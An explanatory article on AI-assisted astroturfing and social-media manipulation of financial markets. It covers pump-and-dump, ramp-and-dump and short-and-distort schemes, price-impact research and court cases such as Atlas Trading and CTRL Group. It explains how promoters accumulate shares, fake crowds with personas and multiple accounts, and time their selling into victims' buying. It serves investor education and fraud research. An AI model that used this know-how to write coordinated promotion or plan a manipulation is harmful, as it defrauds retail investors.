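# AI-generated astroturfing and social-media manipulation of financial markets

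## How does a social-media pump-and-dump make money?

A pump-and-dump is a fraud in which someone buys an asset, drives up its price with false or misleading promotion, and then sells to the people who believed it. The asset is usually a share in a very small company or a little-known crypto token. Promoters once used telephones and printed newsletters, and now they also use social media and messaging apps. Many campaigns involve astroturfing, which means making coordinated promotion look like the independent opinions of many people. They may use personas, which are fake identities that post or chat as if they were real people. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, can write the posts and hold the conversations. The profit still comes from trading in the same way, whether a person or an LLM writes the posts.

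### Why small sums move some prices

A share's quoted price is normally the price of the last trade. On an exchange, sellers post offers at various prices, and a buyer takes the cheapest first. A $50,000 purchase barely moves the price when there are many offers close together, but when there are few, the buyer has to accept increasingly expensive ones, and the last shares cost noticeably more than the first. Traders use the term "price impact" for how far a given amount of buying or selling moves the price.

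Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured it with eight years of account-level records from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Across more than two thousand data points, the average impact of an order grew with the square root of its size:

I = c × σ × √(Q / V)

I is the percentage change in price, Q the number of shares in the order, V the number that trade in a day, and σ the stock's usual daily volatility. The constant c averaged about 0.84. The formula predicts that a $50,000 purchase will raise the price by about 0.05% if the stock trades $50 million a day and has a daily volatility of 2%. If the stock trades $500,000 a day and has a volatility of 6%, the predicted rise is 1.6%, thirty times as much.

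The second figure is only a rough guide. Sato and Kanazawa studied liquid stocks, and according to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the law holds only when the order is a small enough fraction of trading volume. For the most thinly traded shares, one modest order can exceed a whole day's volume, so the formula no longer applies.

Such shares are mostly in microcaps, companies with a small total share value. The *Investor Bulletin* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sets the upper limit at $250 million or $300 million and warns that a trade of any size can move the price by a large percentage when trading volume is low. Reliable information about these companies is also scarce, which makes false information easier to spread, according to the SEC's *Microcap Fraud* page.

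The number of shares people can trade matters more here than a company's total value. CTRL Group, a Hong Kong marketing company listed on Nasdaq, had 15.3 million shares, only about 4 million of which reached the public in its initial public offering. In the spring of 2025, an average of 17,000 shares traded each day, worth roughly $85,000 at $5 a share. These figures come from the Justice Department's *Verified Civil Complaint for Forfeiture* (2026), in which prosecutors allege that manipulators then pumped the stock. In crypto, *Microstructure and Manipulation* (2025) similarly reports that pump-and-dump schemes disproportionately target "dormant" tokens with little trading.

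A thin market alone doesn't make anyone money, though. Suppose a trader's own purchases lift a price by 9%. The early purchases move the price most on the square-root curve, so the average share costs 6% more than the starting price. If the trader then sells everything and the price falls along the same kind of curve, the average share sells for only 3% more than the starting price, and the trader loses 3%. To profit, the manipulator needs other people to buy too, and uses promotion to attract them.

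### Buying, promoting, selling

The SEC's *Pump and Dump Schemes* page describes two parts, the pump and the dump. *Detecting Crypto Pump-and-Dump Schemes* (2025) adds an earlier one, accumulation, in which insiders buy up the token before anyone notices, slowly enough to keep the price low. In the CTRL Group case, the buying in eight of the ten brokerage accounts that the government seized took place between January and March 2025, months before the price jumped.

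Promotion then has to reach beyond the insiders. *Don't You Know, Pump it Up!* (2026), a study of crypto schemes on the messaging app Telegram, hypothesises that organisers may plan in private chats but need massive public exposure to succeed, because someone has to buy when they sell. Traders call those buyers "exit liquidity".

In a hypothetical example, a promoter buys 1,000,000 shares at an average of $0.50, spending $500,000. Promotion lifts the price to $2.00, making the holding worth $2 million on paper. The promoter then sells all the shares at an average of $1.40 and collects $1.4 million. The gain is $900,000 before the cost of the campaign.

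The missing $600,000 was never really there. The $2.00 price describes the latest trade, which may have involved a few hundred shares. Below it stands a list of bids from people willing to buy, and each bid covers a limited number of shares. When the promoter starts to sell, the list might look like this:

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Promoter receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.00 | 100,000 | $200,000 |
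| $1.80 | 200,000 | $360,000 |
| $1.50 | 300,000 | $450,000 |
| $1.15 | 200,000 | $230,000 |
| $0.80 | 200,000 | $160,000 |
| **Average $1.40** | **1,000,000** | **$1,400,000** |

Real selling is messier because new buyers keep arriving during the promotion and other holders are selling too. Selling early holds the price down before it has risen far, but a promoter who waits may run out of buyers or see other holders sell first.

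The $1.4 million comes from the buyers of those million shares. If the price then falls back to $0.50, the shares are worth $500,000 and the buyers have lost $900,000 in total, the same amount the promoter gained. Some of them may have resold at a profit, but that only passes the loss to later buyers. The people drawn in by the promotion can easily lose more than the promoter makes, because they also buy shares from long-standing shareholders and from quick traders who spotted the pump.

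Accounts in a pump-and-dump can profit even when they sell far below the peak, as in the CTRL Group case. The stock closed at about $4.90 on June 2, 2025, peaked at $54.91 on June 4, and closed at $5.76 on June 6. From June 3 to 5, the ten accounts sold 803,617 shares for about $10.55 million, or about $13 each, less than a quarter of the peak price. Three of the accounts sold all their shares on June 5 for under $10 each. Prosecutors still put the accounts' net profit on the stock at about $6.3 million, including some earlier sales. The accounts' sales made up only about 1% of the 78 million shares traded in those three days.

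Leuz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?*, matched 470 schemes to the trading records of more than 110,000 customers of a German bank. Nearly 8% of the active retail investors had bought into at least one scheme, and they lost nearly 30% on average. Leuz and colleagues (2017), summarizing an earlier draft that covered 421 schemes, reported that the average stake was close to €7,000 and that 36% of participants had bought into more than one scheme. Many regularly traded penny stocks, and Leuz and colleagues suspect that some of them seek out these schemes as a kind of lottery. Those buyers don't need to believe the claims about the company if they expect someone else to pay more for the shares later.

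### What astroturfing adds

A single enthusiastic post about an unknown company is weak evidence, and most readers know it. Many strangers saying the same thing is much stronger evidence, but only if they reached their views separately. Suppose a reader thinks that one honest tip doubles the odds of a stock rising. Ten independent tips would then multiply the odds by about a thousand, while ten tips from one author under ten names would still only double them. Readers don't do this calculation as they scroll, but it shows the value of the independence that astroturfers fake. An apparent crowd also attracts the gamblers, because it suggests that many other buyers are coming.

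The posts do not have to say anything false about the company. In the CTRL Group case, prosecutors describe hundreds of identical comments on X, Reddit and other platforms, some with little more than the ticker symbol, the words "Here We Go" and a link to a chat group. This astroturfing was fairly crude, because anyone who searched for the phrase could have seen the copies.

A manipulator can fake a crowd of traders as well as a crowd of posters. In one case, ten trading accounts belonged on paper to ten different people, but login records tied several of them to the same computers. Prosecutors say manipulators commonly use multiple accounts this way to make interest in a stock look wide and diverse and to keep any single account from attracting suspicion.

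### Scalping, short-and-distort and wash trading

Scalping is recommending an asset while secretly selling it or planning to sell it. (Day traders use the same word for a lawful style of rapid trading.) The SEC (2017) applied the term to a stock analyst who agreed to a bar from the industry after publishing recommendations through three websites. Unlike the promoter in a typical pump-and-dump, a scalper may tell the truth about the company, since the deception concerns the scalper's own trades. The SEC's *Investor Alert* on newsletters lists touting as a separate offence: promoting a stock without properly disclosing payment for doing so. A tout can earn a fee without owning any shares. Scalping and touting often occur together, and the SEC (2024) accuses a Rhode Island promoter of doing both through Twitter, Instagram, chatrooms and text messages.

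A short-and-distort scheme reverses the pump-and-dump. The manipulator borrows shares and sells them, spreads false bad news, then buys the shares back at a lower price and returns them to the lender. Someone who sells 100,000 borrowed shares at $10 and buys them back at $7 makes $300,000 before costs. The main losers are holders who sell in the panic. Shares of the most thinly traded stocks can be hard to borrow, and if the price rises, the manipulator can lose far more than the original stake.

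Wash trading is trading with oneself or an accomplice to fake market activity. The asset only moves between cooperating accounts, so the trades themselves earn nothing and usually cost some fees. They make money indirectly, by making a token with little or no real trading look active to people, rankings and programs that treat volume as a sign of interest. A campaign can combine this fake market data with the fake opinions used in astroturfing.

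### The ramp-and-dump

In a ramp-and-dump, organisers profit by coaching victims in private chat groups to buy a stock that the organisers already hold. According to the FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs* (2025), a social-media advertisement or an "accidental" text message leads victims to an online investment club, usually on a secure messaging app. The organisers may impersonate real brokerage firms or well-known analysts, and some of the members may be bots or fake accounts. The organisers secretly control a large holding of a low-priced stock and encourage the club to buy it for several weeks or months. Once the price is high enough, they sell their own shares, and the members still hold theirs when the price collapses. By July 2025, complaints to the FBI that mention the scheme had risen by at least 300% from 2024, though the number of complaints doesn't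 show how many schemes exist.

According to an *Investor Alert* from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, the fake advisers often begin with a famous, heavily traded stock and only later move the group to an obscure one. They then tell members which shares to buy, how many, when and at what price. At some point the victims find that they can't sell. When victims report losses, the scammers often promise to win the money back if the victims send more.

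A ramp-and-dump organiser can largely solve the promoter's selling problem by telling victims what price to bid. In the $900,000 example, the promoter had to accept whatever bids were waiting.

The Justice Department's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025) alleges a pump-and-dump in shares of China Liberal Education, a Cayman Islands holding company listed on Nasdaq. One victim had answered a Facebook advertisement in November 2024 and received friendly investment advice on WhatsApp for two months. On January 22, 2025, the supposed adviser told the victim to set a buy price of $5.37, and the victim bought about 102,100 shares for about $548,000. The same day, three accounts sold about 22 million shares, which had reportedly cost $0.60 each, at an average of $5.36.

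The price kept rising despite this selling, reaching $7.75 at the close on January 29, while the advisers urged their groups to buy more and hold. The next day it opened at about $1.02 and closed at about $0.15. The end of the coaching doesn't fully explain that fall, because the market had just learned that the company had about 269 million shares outstanding, not 29 million. The government later obtained forfeiture of about $214 million, which a court order allows it to return to confirmed victims, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney's Office in Chicago Obtains Forfeiture of $214 Million*.

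### When no real price moves

An investment confidence scam can look identical to a ramp-and-dump for weeks, with the same advertisements, WhatsApp groups and patient advisers. But the victim's money goes to a fake platform that shows invented balances and gains, and no order ever reaches a market. *SEC Charges Entities in $15 Million Investment Confidence Scams Run via WhatsApp* (2026) reports that the SEC used the term in September 2026 when it charged several entities with taking at least $15 million from hundreds of investors. The bait in that case was supposed AI stock trading, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026). EconoTimes' *SEC charges eight entities over alleged $37 million crypto fraud* describes a similar case that the SEC brought in November, involving fake crypto platforms and more than $37 million.

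Unlike someone running a pump-and-dump, the operator of a fake trading platform doesn't need to buy shares or time their sale. If a victim deposits $10,000, the operator takes all of it, and there are no trades for market surveillance to detect. Victims of a pump-and-dump own a real asset, but they bought it at an inflated price. The distorted price also misleads people who trade the asset without ever seeing the promotion.

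A chatbot that wins a victim's trust for a fake platform shows that software can help defraud that person, but not that it can move a market. Outsiders can easily confuse this kind of fraud with market manipulation, particularly as FINRA finds that some scammers pitch both stocks and crypto within a single chat group. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the victim's money ever bought a real asset in a real market.

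## How much do false posts move prices?

The profit from a pump-and-dump depends on how much other people buy in response to the promotion. Economists began to model that response in the early 1990s and later measured it in studies of spam emails, paid articles and tweets. Planted messages about very small stocks tend to come with price gains of a few per cent, which later reverse. In the largest markets, a false report can change total market value by more than $100 billion, but usually only for minutes.

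### Why anyone follows a manipulator

A trader who buys a stock and then sells it usually loses money if no other investors buy in response. Allen and Gale (1992), in *Stock-Price Manipulation*, showed that a trader with no special information can still profit if other investors think there is some chance that the trader knows something. It can be reasonable for them to follow the trader, because some large purchases do come from people who know about a takeover, and investors who ignore every unexplained purchase will miss those.

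Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, put this idea into a model that shows how far the price can rise. An insider knows whether a company's shares will turn out to be worth a lot or a little. Outsiders, called information seekers, see only prices, trading volume and rumours. When a large buyer appears, they can't tell an insider with good news from a manipulator, so they buy as well and push the price up to P:

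P = P₀ + N/(N + 1) × (v − P₀)

P₀ is the starting price, N is the number of information seekers, and v is the average value of the shares given that a large buyer has appeared.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of good news, and the shares will be worth $10 with it and $2 without it. The starting price is then $2.80. If manipulators turn up in another 10% of cases, half of all large purchases are genuine, so the average value of the shares after a large purchase, v, is $6, and nine seekers bid the price up to $5.68. If manipulators turn up in 30% of cases, v is $4 and the price reaches only $3.88. If they turn up every time there is no good news, the seekers learn nothing from a purchase and the price stays at $2.80. Manipulators can therefore raise the price much only if honest buyers are reasonably common.

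More information seekers make the problem worse because they compete for shares, and the manipulator sells to them. With one seeker in the first example instead of nine, the price would reach only $4.40. Manipulation works in the model only if genuine insiders sometimes sell early, because otherwise selling would expose the manipulator.

Readers of a rumour also have to weigh the chance that it comes from someone who knows the facts. Aggarwal and Wu expect many false rumours to fail because the person spreading them isn't credible enough.

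Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, explained how a source can lie and keep its credibility. Even an honest insider or market guru is often wrong, because private information is noisy, so the public can't easily tell a lie from a mistake. If an honest tipster is right 60% of the time and a dishonest one, who slips in some lies, is right 50% of the time, then ten tips with five right reduce the odds that the tipster is honest by less than a fifth. After a hundred tips with fifty right, the odds are about an eighth of where they began, but by then a dishonest tipster has had plenty of time to trade. They concluded that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary where outsiders can't easily check the truth.

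### Stock spam

Stock spam gave researchers an early chance to measure the effect. Stock spammers don't seek replies or sell a product, so the only visible result is trading in the stock.

Frieder and Zittrain (2007), in *Spam Works*, searched 1.8 million spam messages for those that promoted stocks on the Pink Sheets, a lightly regulated American market for small companies. They matched these messages to prices and trading volumes from January 2004 to July 2005, covering more than 500 stocks with an average price of $0.67. For comparison, they used randomly chosen Pink Sheets stocks that no spammer had promoted.

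From the day before a campaign began to the day of heaviest spam, the promoted stocks gained about 0.7 percentage points more per day than the others. Afterwards they returned about 1.1 points less per day than the others. On days with spam, a promoted stock was the most heavily traded one in the sample 70% of the time, compared with 4% on days without.

Frieder and Zittrain also calculated returns for spammers and recipients in the more intensive campaigns. A spammer who bought the day before the emails went out and sold on the peak day would have gained 4.29% on average, before costs. A recipient who bought on the peak day and sold two days after the campaign ended would have lost about 5.5%. Actual victims may do much worse. The German bank customers whom Leuz and colleagues studied lost nearly 30% on average on their real trades, though the schemes involved weren't limited to spam.

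The spammer's gain is modest. China World Trade Corp., the most aggressively promoted stock in the sample, traded only $36,842 on its heaviest day of spam. A spammer who managed to sell $20,000 of such a stock would earn around $860 at the average return of about 4.3%. The gap between buying and selling prices, which can be several per cent in such stocks, might take most of that. Spam made business sense because it cost almost nothing to send, so a spammer could run many campaigns.

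Other studies also found short-lived price effects. According to Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009), *The Effect of Stock Spam on Financial Markets* (Böhme and Holz, 2006) examined 111 stocks between November 2004 and February 2006 and found significant effects on both returns and volume. The price effect disappeared within four days. The sample began with 391 stocks, but the rest were dropped because price data were missing, which may have removed many of the most thinly traded ones. *Does 'Pump and Dump' Affect Stock Markets?* (Bouraoui, 2015) examined 110 penny stocks from 2006 to 2008 and found a significant price rise on the first day, followed by a significant fall over the next few days.

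Nelson, Price and Rountree (2013), in *Are Individual Investors Influenced by the Optimism and Credibility of Stock Spam*, studied companies that investors had barely heard of before the spam arrived, and found that the market reaction also varied predictably with what the messages claimed. Many of the emails in Frieder and Zittrain's collection disclosed that the sender, or whoever had paid for the email, was likely to be selling the stock at the same time, yet enough people bought it to raise trading volume.

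### Paid articles

An article on an investment website looks more respectable than spam. Rick Pearson, a regular contributor to the site Seeking Alpha, found in an undercover investigation that public relations firms were paying authors to promote stocks without disclosing the payment, and he took his evidence to the SEC. In one article from September 2013, the author praised Biozone's drug-delivery technology. The SEC later alleged that the company had stopped developing it in mid-2012.

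*Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) compares 171 paid promotional articles, by 20 authors about 47 companies, with 334 unpaid articles by the same authors. This helps to separate the effect of the promotion from the effect of a popular writer. Over the three days after publication, abnormal trading volume rose by more than 50% relative to the unpaid articles, and price volatility rose by roughly 40%. Stock prices for the smallest tenth of companies rose by an average of 8% over six months, but within a year they were 2.5% below where they started.

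Kogan and colleagues then ran a language-based test for deception on about 350,000 articles from Seeking Alpha and a rival site, Motley Fool. They found the same pattern in the smallest companies, but much weaker, and no price effect in large ones. The weaker result is hard to interpret because the articles the test classified as fake had, on average, an estimated 45% probability of being fake, so more than half may have been honest. Mixing honest articles into the fake group would shrink the measured difference even if fake articles had a large effect.

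*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, which also covers fake Seeking Alpha articles that the SEC exposed, reports contrary results. The fake articles attracted much more attention than legitimate ones, but trading volume rose by less, and the market appeared to price the fake stories correctly. The two studies' price results may be compatible if most of the mispricing occurs in the smallest companies and builds up over months, since a study of the days around publication would miss it. The studies disagree more directly about volume, which the choice of comparison articles could explain.

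Evidence on anonymous promotion is also mixed. Institutional Investor's *Secretly Insiders Are Likely Promoting Their Companies on Seeking Alpha* reports that Cornell researchers found signs that company insiders contribute anonymous articles to the site before trading their own stock. Its headline adds that this barely moves markets.

Negative articles may move prices more. Joshua Mitts, a law professor, examined 2,900 attacks on mid-sized and large companies on the same site. After pseudonymous attacks, the stock fell and then sharply recovered, a pattern that amounted to more than $20.1 billion of mispricing. That averages at least $7 million per pseudonymous article, a small part of the value of a company worth billions. He also found unusual options trading around publication, though he couldn't identify the traders. According to Mitts, once the market works out that a pseudonymous author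 is spreading baseless rumours, the author starts again under a new name. The slow loss of credibility that tipsters suffer in Benabou and Laroque's theory then hardly matters.

Price moves in individual cases can be far larger. Moss's *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* describes how shares in Farmland Partners fell about 40% in 2018 after a pseudonymous author suggested that the company had made up earnings and might become insolvent. The company called the claims false and materially misleading.

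After the SEC made its investigation of the fraud public, investors traded less on all articles on these platforms, including the honest ones. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5%, according to Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*. In an earlier draft, they found no comparable decline in trading on articles in the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times.

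### Tweets and bots

In *Market Manipulation and Suspicious Stock Recommendations on Social Media* (2017), Thomas Renault analysed millions of tweets about small companies. When the number of tweets about a company jumped, its share price typically rose sharply that day and fell back over the following trading week. The reversal was stronger when stock promoters had produced the jump, even after he accounted for press releases and earlier returns. This comparison between promoters and other users is the most useful part of the study, because ordinary excitement can also fade.

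*Social Media Bots and Stock Markets* (Fan, Talavera and Tran, 2020) examines tweets about 55 companies from the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. It found that the activity of social bots, accounts run wholly or partly by software, was correlated with returns, volatility and trading volume, both from day to day and within the day. This is weaker evidence of manipulation than Renault's because many bots only repeat headlines and price alerts, so the correlation could come from bots reacting to price moves rather than causing them.

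The messages in all of these studies date from before LLMs were in wide use.

### Promoters choose the stock and the moment

Researchers can't randomly assign false promotion to companies, because that would be fraud. They have to study campaigns whose organisers picked the stock and the day, probably for reasons that also affect the price.

A spammer may wait for a stock to start rising before sending anything, or may cause the rise by buying, in which case the price would have gone up even if nobody had read the emails. Frieder and Zittrain couldn't see who was trading, so they couldn't separate these explanations. However, the promoted stocks did significantly worse afterwards than NASDAQ stocks that had risen by a similar amount, which makes it less likely that they were simply falling back after a good week.

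Kogan and colleagues also found that small companies were more likely to issue press releases and regulatory filings at the same time as the fake articles, and that insiders had positioned themselves to benefit. They tried to control for this, but the 8% rise still reflects the whole publicity effort, not just the articles, over a period when many other things can happen to a small company.

A later reversal is better evidence that promotion inflated a stock's price than the rise itself, because a rise caused by good news should usually last. When promoted stocks repeatedly fall back and similar stocks don't, the promotion, or the trading that went with it, probably pushed them above their value. But a reversal doesn't show how much of the rise the posts themselves caused.

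The choice of cases also greatly affects the estimates. Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 manipulation cases that the SEC pursued between 1990 and 2001, and had complete trading data for 51 stocks. Prices rose by 221% on average by the first half of the manipulation and by another 174% by the second half, then fell by 27% over the following year. A few extreme cases probably pull those averages up. The SEC also doesn't bring a case over every failed campaign, and the cases it did bring usually involved more than talk. About 56% included rumours, and 40% used wash trades or accounts in other people's names. Spam studies include campaigns whether or not they worked, which helps explain why their estimates are around 4% rather than 200%.

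### Sudden shocks to large markets

The clearest evidence that a false message can move a price comes from a few cases in which prices jumped within minutes of the message. In most of them, nothing else explains the timing.

| Date | False message | Size of the move | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 23, 2013 | The Associated Press's hacked Twitter account reported explosions at the White House and an injured president | S&P 500 down almost 1%, about $136 billion, within three minutes | Within minutes |
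| May 22, 2023 | A fake image, probably AI-generated, showed an explosion near the Pentagon | S&P 500 down by 0.3% at most | Within minutes |
| January 9, 2024 | The SEC's hacked X account announced approval of bitcoin exchange-traded funds | Bitcoin up more than $1,000, or about 2% | Reversed after a correction about 15 minutes later, then fell below the starting price |
| April 7, 2025 | Headlines said that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs | S&P 500 went from a loss of over 4% that morning to a gain of over 3%, adding more than $2 trillion | Lost most of the gain within about half an hour |

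*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of AI trading agents that act on fabricated news, gives an estimate of $136 billion for the market value lost after the hacked Associated Press tweet of 2013. The estimate compares prices before the tweet with the bottom of the dip, which lasted only minutes. Only investors who sold during those minutes, including through automatic orders, lost money.

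Not all of these were attempts to manipulate prices for profit. The Syrian Electronic Army, which hijacked the Associated Press account, was a group of hackers who supported the Syrian government. The tariff headline seems to have begun with people misunderstanding a television interview with a presidential adviser. But traders who believe a false report react the same way whether it is a mistake or a lie, so the episode still shows how much a few words can move the market.

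The shocks differed in size partly because the claims differed in credibility. Traders trusted the Associated Press and the SEC's account far more than an odd picture from little-known accounts. Two of the false messages were also close to the truth. The SEC approved the bitcoin funds the next day, and on April 9 President Trump announced a 90-day pause on most of the new tariffs, which sent the S&P 500 up by 9.5%. Traders who bought on the false tariff headline were right that a pause was plausible and would be worth trillions.

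### Why thin stocks and large indices behave differently

A false report about the White House is easy to check, and reporters in the building contradicted the tweet within minutes. Thousands of professional traders follow the S&P 500, and any who realise that a fall is unjustified can immediately buy index futures in large amounts. Their buying restores the price even if the people who sold still believe the report.

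Few people have a reason to check claims about a thinly traded stock, and a claim may be too vague to refute, such as a prediction that the shares are about to rise sharply. The company may not publish reliable accounts. A sceptic who wants to sell an inflated stock short often can't find shares to borrow, and even one who can may stand to gain only a few thousand dollars, which doesn't pay for the research. So an inflated price can last for days or months, until the promotion stops and sellers outnumber new buyers.

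Aggarwal and Wu's cases are consistent with this. About 48% involved stocks on over-the-counter markets such as the Pink Sheets, and only 2% involved stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, although its companies were worth far more. Thin trading may not be the whole explanation, because NASDAQ's market for small companies had only two cases. Aggarwal and Wu attribute this to its stricter disclosure and trading rules.

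Someone who plants a false report about an index must already hold a position and close it within minutes, ahead of professional traders and their programs. The index is deep enough to absorb a large order, so a very fast trader could make a lot of money. A manipulator of a thinly traded stock has much more time, but a large holding is hard to sell, which is why ramp-and-dump organisers coach their victims and crypto pump groups gather many buyers at the same moment.

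### GameStop and the real crowd

In January 2021, shares in GameStop, an American video-game retailer, rose from under $20 to a peak of $483 in less than a month. Users of the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets had urged each other to buy and hold. Professional investors had sold short more shares than were available for public trading, and some had to buy shares back at rising prices. SEC staff concluded in October 2021 that this forced buying was only a small part of total buying, and that enthusiasm among investors had kept the price up for weeks.

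The trade looked a lot like a pump. Thousands of accounts repeated the same slogans, many buyers cared little about the company's earnings, and latecomers lost heavily when the price collapsed. But many of the leading voices were real people who believed in the trade and posted screenshots of their own holdings. They openly wanted others to buy, and they didn't pretend to be strangers who had reached the same opinion separately.

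Reports differed on the role of bots in the 2021 GameStop rally. Reddit's chief executive told Congress that the company's analysis had found no significant role for bots or foreign agents in the WallStreetBets forum. PiiQ Media, a cybersecurity firm, reported bot-like accounts promoting GameStop on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Both could be right, since they looked at different platforms and a real crowd attracts bots used to sell things.

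The detector in *AIMM* (Neela, 2025) could easily mistake genuine enthusiasm for manipulation. It rates accounts as bot-like mainly because they post more than ten times a day, and to a lesser extent because they stick to one or two forums. It also looks for posts with nearly identical wording. An obsessive r/wallstreetbets member who repeats the forum's catchphrases all day would trigger all three signals. Neela reports that the system flagged GameStop 22 days before the peak, but the social-media signals were synthetic, built to match published descriptions of such episodes, because the original Reddit data were no longer available. The test set held only three positive cases, and labelling a surge like GameStop's as manipulation assumes what the detector is supposed to determine.

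## What have prosecutions of stock promoters shown?

Price studies usually don't reveal who wrote the posts, who held the shares or who ended up with the money. Court cases sometimes do, though their evidence varies in strength. A guilty plea or a jury verdict establishes facts. In a settlement with the SEC, the defendant often neither admits nor denies the allegations. An indictment or a civil complaint gives only the government's side, and most of the recent cases have not gone past that stage.

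### Message boards and paid articles

Jonathan Lebed, a 15-year-old from New Jersey, settled a stock-manipulation case with the SEC in September 2000. According to the SEC, he bought large blocks of a thinly traded stock eleven times between August 1999 and February 2000. Within hours of buying, he posted hundreds of messages about the stock on Yahoo Finance's message boards under several invented names. In one message, he predicted that a $2 stock would soon trade above $20. He usually sold within a day, sometimes placing the sell order in advance so he wouldn't miss the rise while at school.

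Lebed, a teenager acting alone, bought the stocks, wrote posts promoting them under different names so that they seemed to come from many people, and then sold his shares. The SEC put his gains on these trades at $272,826, or about $25,000 per stock. He repaid that amount with interest, $285,000 in total, without admitting or denying the accusations.

In April 2017 the SEC announced cases over paid articles like those Rick Pearson had exposed. These schemes involved more division of labour, with public companies hiring promotion firms and the firms hiring the writers. The SEC brought actions against 27 people and firms, and 17 had settled by the time of the announcement, for amounts between about $2,200 and nearly $3 million. The SEC found that more than 250 of the articles falsely stated that nobody had paid the writer. Some promotion firms had made writers sign agreements not to disclose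 the payments.

One writer published under his own name and at least nine pseudonyms. He presented one of these personas as an analyst and fund manager with almost 20 years of experience. Unlike Lebed, the writers could earn a fee whether or not the stock rose.

### Atlas Trading

In December 2022, the SEC and the Justice Department charged eight people in the Atlas Trading case, named after a stock-trading forum on Discord. According to the SEC (2022), seven of them had presented themselves as successful traders since at least January 2020 and had gained hundreds of thousands of followers on Twitter and Discord.

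The SEC alleges that the promoters bought a stock and then posted price targets, or told their followers that they were buying, holding or adding to their positions. When the price or trading volume rose, they allegedly sold, as they did regularly, without having disclosed that they planned to. Daniel Knight, whom the SEC accused of aiding the others, co-hosted a podcast that promoted many of them as expert traders. He also allegedly traded in concert with them. The SEC's investigation began with a referral from its own examiners in Boston.

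The SEC described a $100 million scheme, and prosecutors alleged in the criminal indictment that the defendants made $114 million in profit. The promoters allegedly lied mostly about themselves. Followers who read that a skilled trader was adding to a position would reasonably take it as a sign of confidence, but prosecutors say the trader was often preparing to sell.

Knight pleaded guilty. The other seven asked the court to dismiss the indictment, and a federal judge in Texas did so in March 2024, before any trial.

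### The quarrel over what the followers lost

The judge's decision depended on whether the followers had lost any property. Federal fraud statutes protect money and property, and the Supreme Court had recently narrowed them in Ciminelli v. United States (2023). Ciminelli's construction company had paid a lobbyist to help it win state-funded work. Prosecutors argued only that he had deprived the victim of information it needed to decide how to use its money. The Court held that such information isn't property, so withholding it isn't enough for a fraud conviction.

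The Texas judge thought the Atlas Trading indictment had the same flaw. By the judge's reasoning, a follower who paid $5 for a share trading at $5 received a share worth that amount, and lacked only the knowledge that the promoter planned to sell. The judge also relied on the prosecutors' own wording, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The prosecutors had written that the defendants maximised their trading profits "often at the expense of" their followers, which suggested to the judge that the followers' losses were incidental to the scheme.

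The Supreme Court then decided Kousisis v. United States in May 2025. Kousisis had won contracts with a state transport department by falsely promising to subcontract some of the work to a disadvantaged business, which he used only as a pass-through. He argued that he hadn't meant to leave the state worse off. The Court rejected this defence, holding that a person who lies to obtain someone's money commits fraud even if the victim gets something of equal value in return.

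That undercut the dismissal in Texas. On October 2, 2025, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reinstated the indictment in *United States of America v. Edward Constantinescu*. Judge Engelhardt (2025) wrote for the panel that the defendants' alleged use of false statements to get money from their followers was enough to support the indictment. It didn't matter that the followers received shares at the market price, or that the defendants wanted to profit rather than to hurt anyone.

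The panel also pointed to an earlier ruling that a victim's loss doesn't have to be the source of the defendant's gain. This helps prosecutors in stock cases because exchanges match buyers and sellers anonymously. A promoter may sell shares to a day trader who has never seen the tweet, while a follower buys from someone else.

The idea that the followers got fair value has a simpler problem, which the panel didn't need to address. If the promotion pushed a stock from $3 to $5, the $5 price was partly a product of the lie, because other people who had also been deceived helped raise it.

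Quinn Emanuel argues that the ruling requires courts to identify the "object" of a scheme but gives little guidance on how to do it. The builders in Ciminelli also wanted money, and hid information only because it helped them get paid. The cases may differ because the prosecutors in Ciminelli rested their whole case on the lost information, whereas the Texas indictment described followers whom the defendants had tricked into spending money. If so, whether a scheme is a crime may depend partly on how prosecutors describe it.

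The appeals panel had to treat the accusations against the seven remaining defendants as true to decide whether the alleged conduct was a crime. The defendants conceded only that the indictment adequately alleged deception. The ruling sent the case back to the district court, where prosecutors still had to prove the accusations.

In October 2021, in a smaller Twitter case, the SEC accused Steven Gallagher, an Ohio man who posted as @AlexDelarge6553, of encouraging thousands of followers to buy little-known stocks while he secretly sold them, a practice known as scalping. It alleged that he gained more than $1 million. In September 2025, a jury found against him in the case, which covered 31 stocks. Investigators can often test an accusation of scalping by comparing a promoter's posts with their brokerage records minute by minute.

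### Sham advisers in private chats

Many of the newer cases involve promoters who use private chat groups instead of public followings, which is consistent with the FBI's report of a sharp rise in ramp-and-dump complaints in 2025. These promoters usually have no reputation, so they use someone else's or invent one.

In November 2025, a grand jury indicted Guanhua Su, a Hong Kong man also known as Michael, according to the Justice Department's *Hong Kong Businessman Indicted for Role in Filing False SEC Investment Adviser*. Prosecutors allege that between February 2023 and March 2025, he and others created at least ten shell companies and filed SEC investment adviser forms for them that contained false statements about matters such as their main offices and chief officers. An investor who looked up one of these companies in SEC records would have found what appeared to be a real advisory firm.

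According to the indictment, Su's alleged co-conspirators posed in WhatsApp chats in April 2024 as financial advisers at two of the shell companies. They told investors to buy stock in a Chinese company listed on Nasdaq, promising returns of 300% to 500% and full compensation for any losses. While the investors were buying, foreign brokerage accounts sold as much as $211 million of the stock. On April 17, its price fell by about 88%.

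The $211 million is the value of the shares sold, not the profit, and prosecutors don't say that Su received it. The charges against him concern the false forms and a conspiracy to commit securities fraud. The SEC's inspector general, who investigates abuse of the agency's own processes, ran the investigation with help from FINRA's market surveillance staff. Su is presumed innocent unless convicted.

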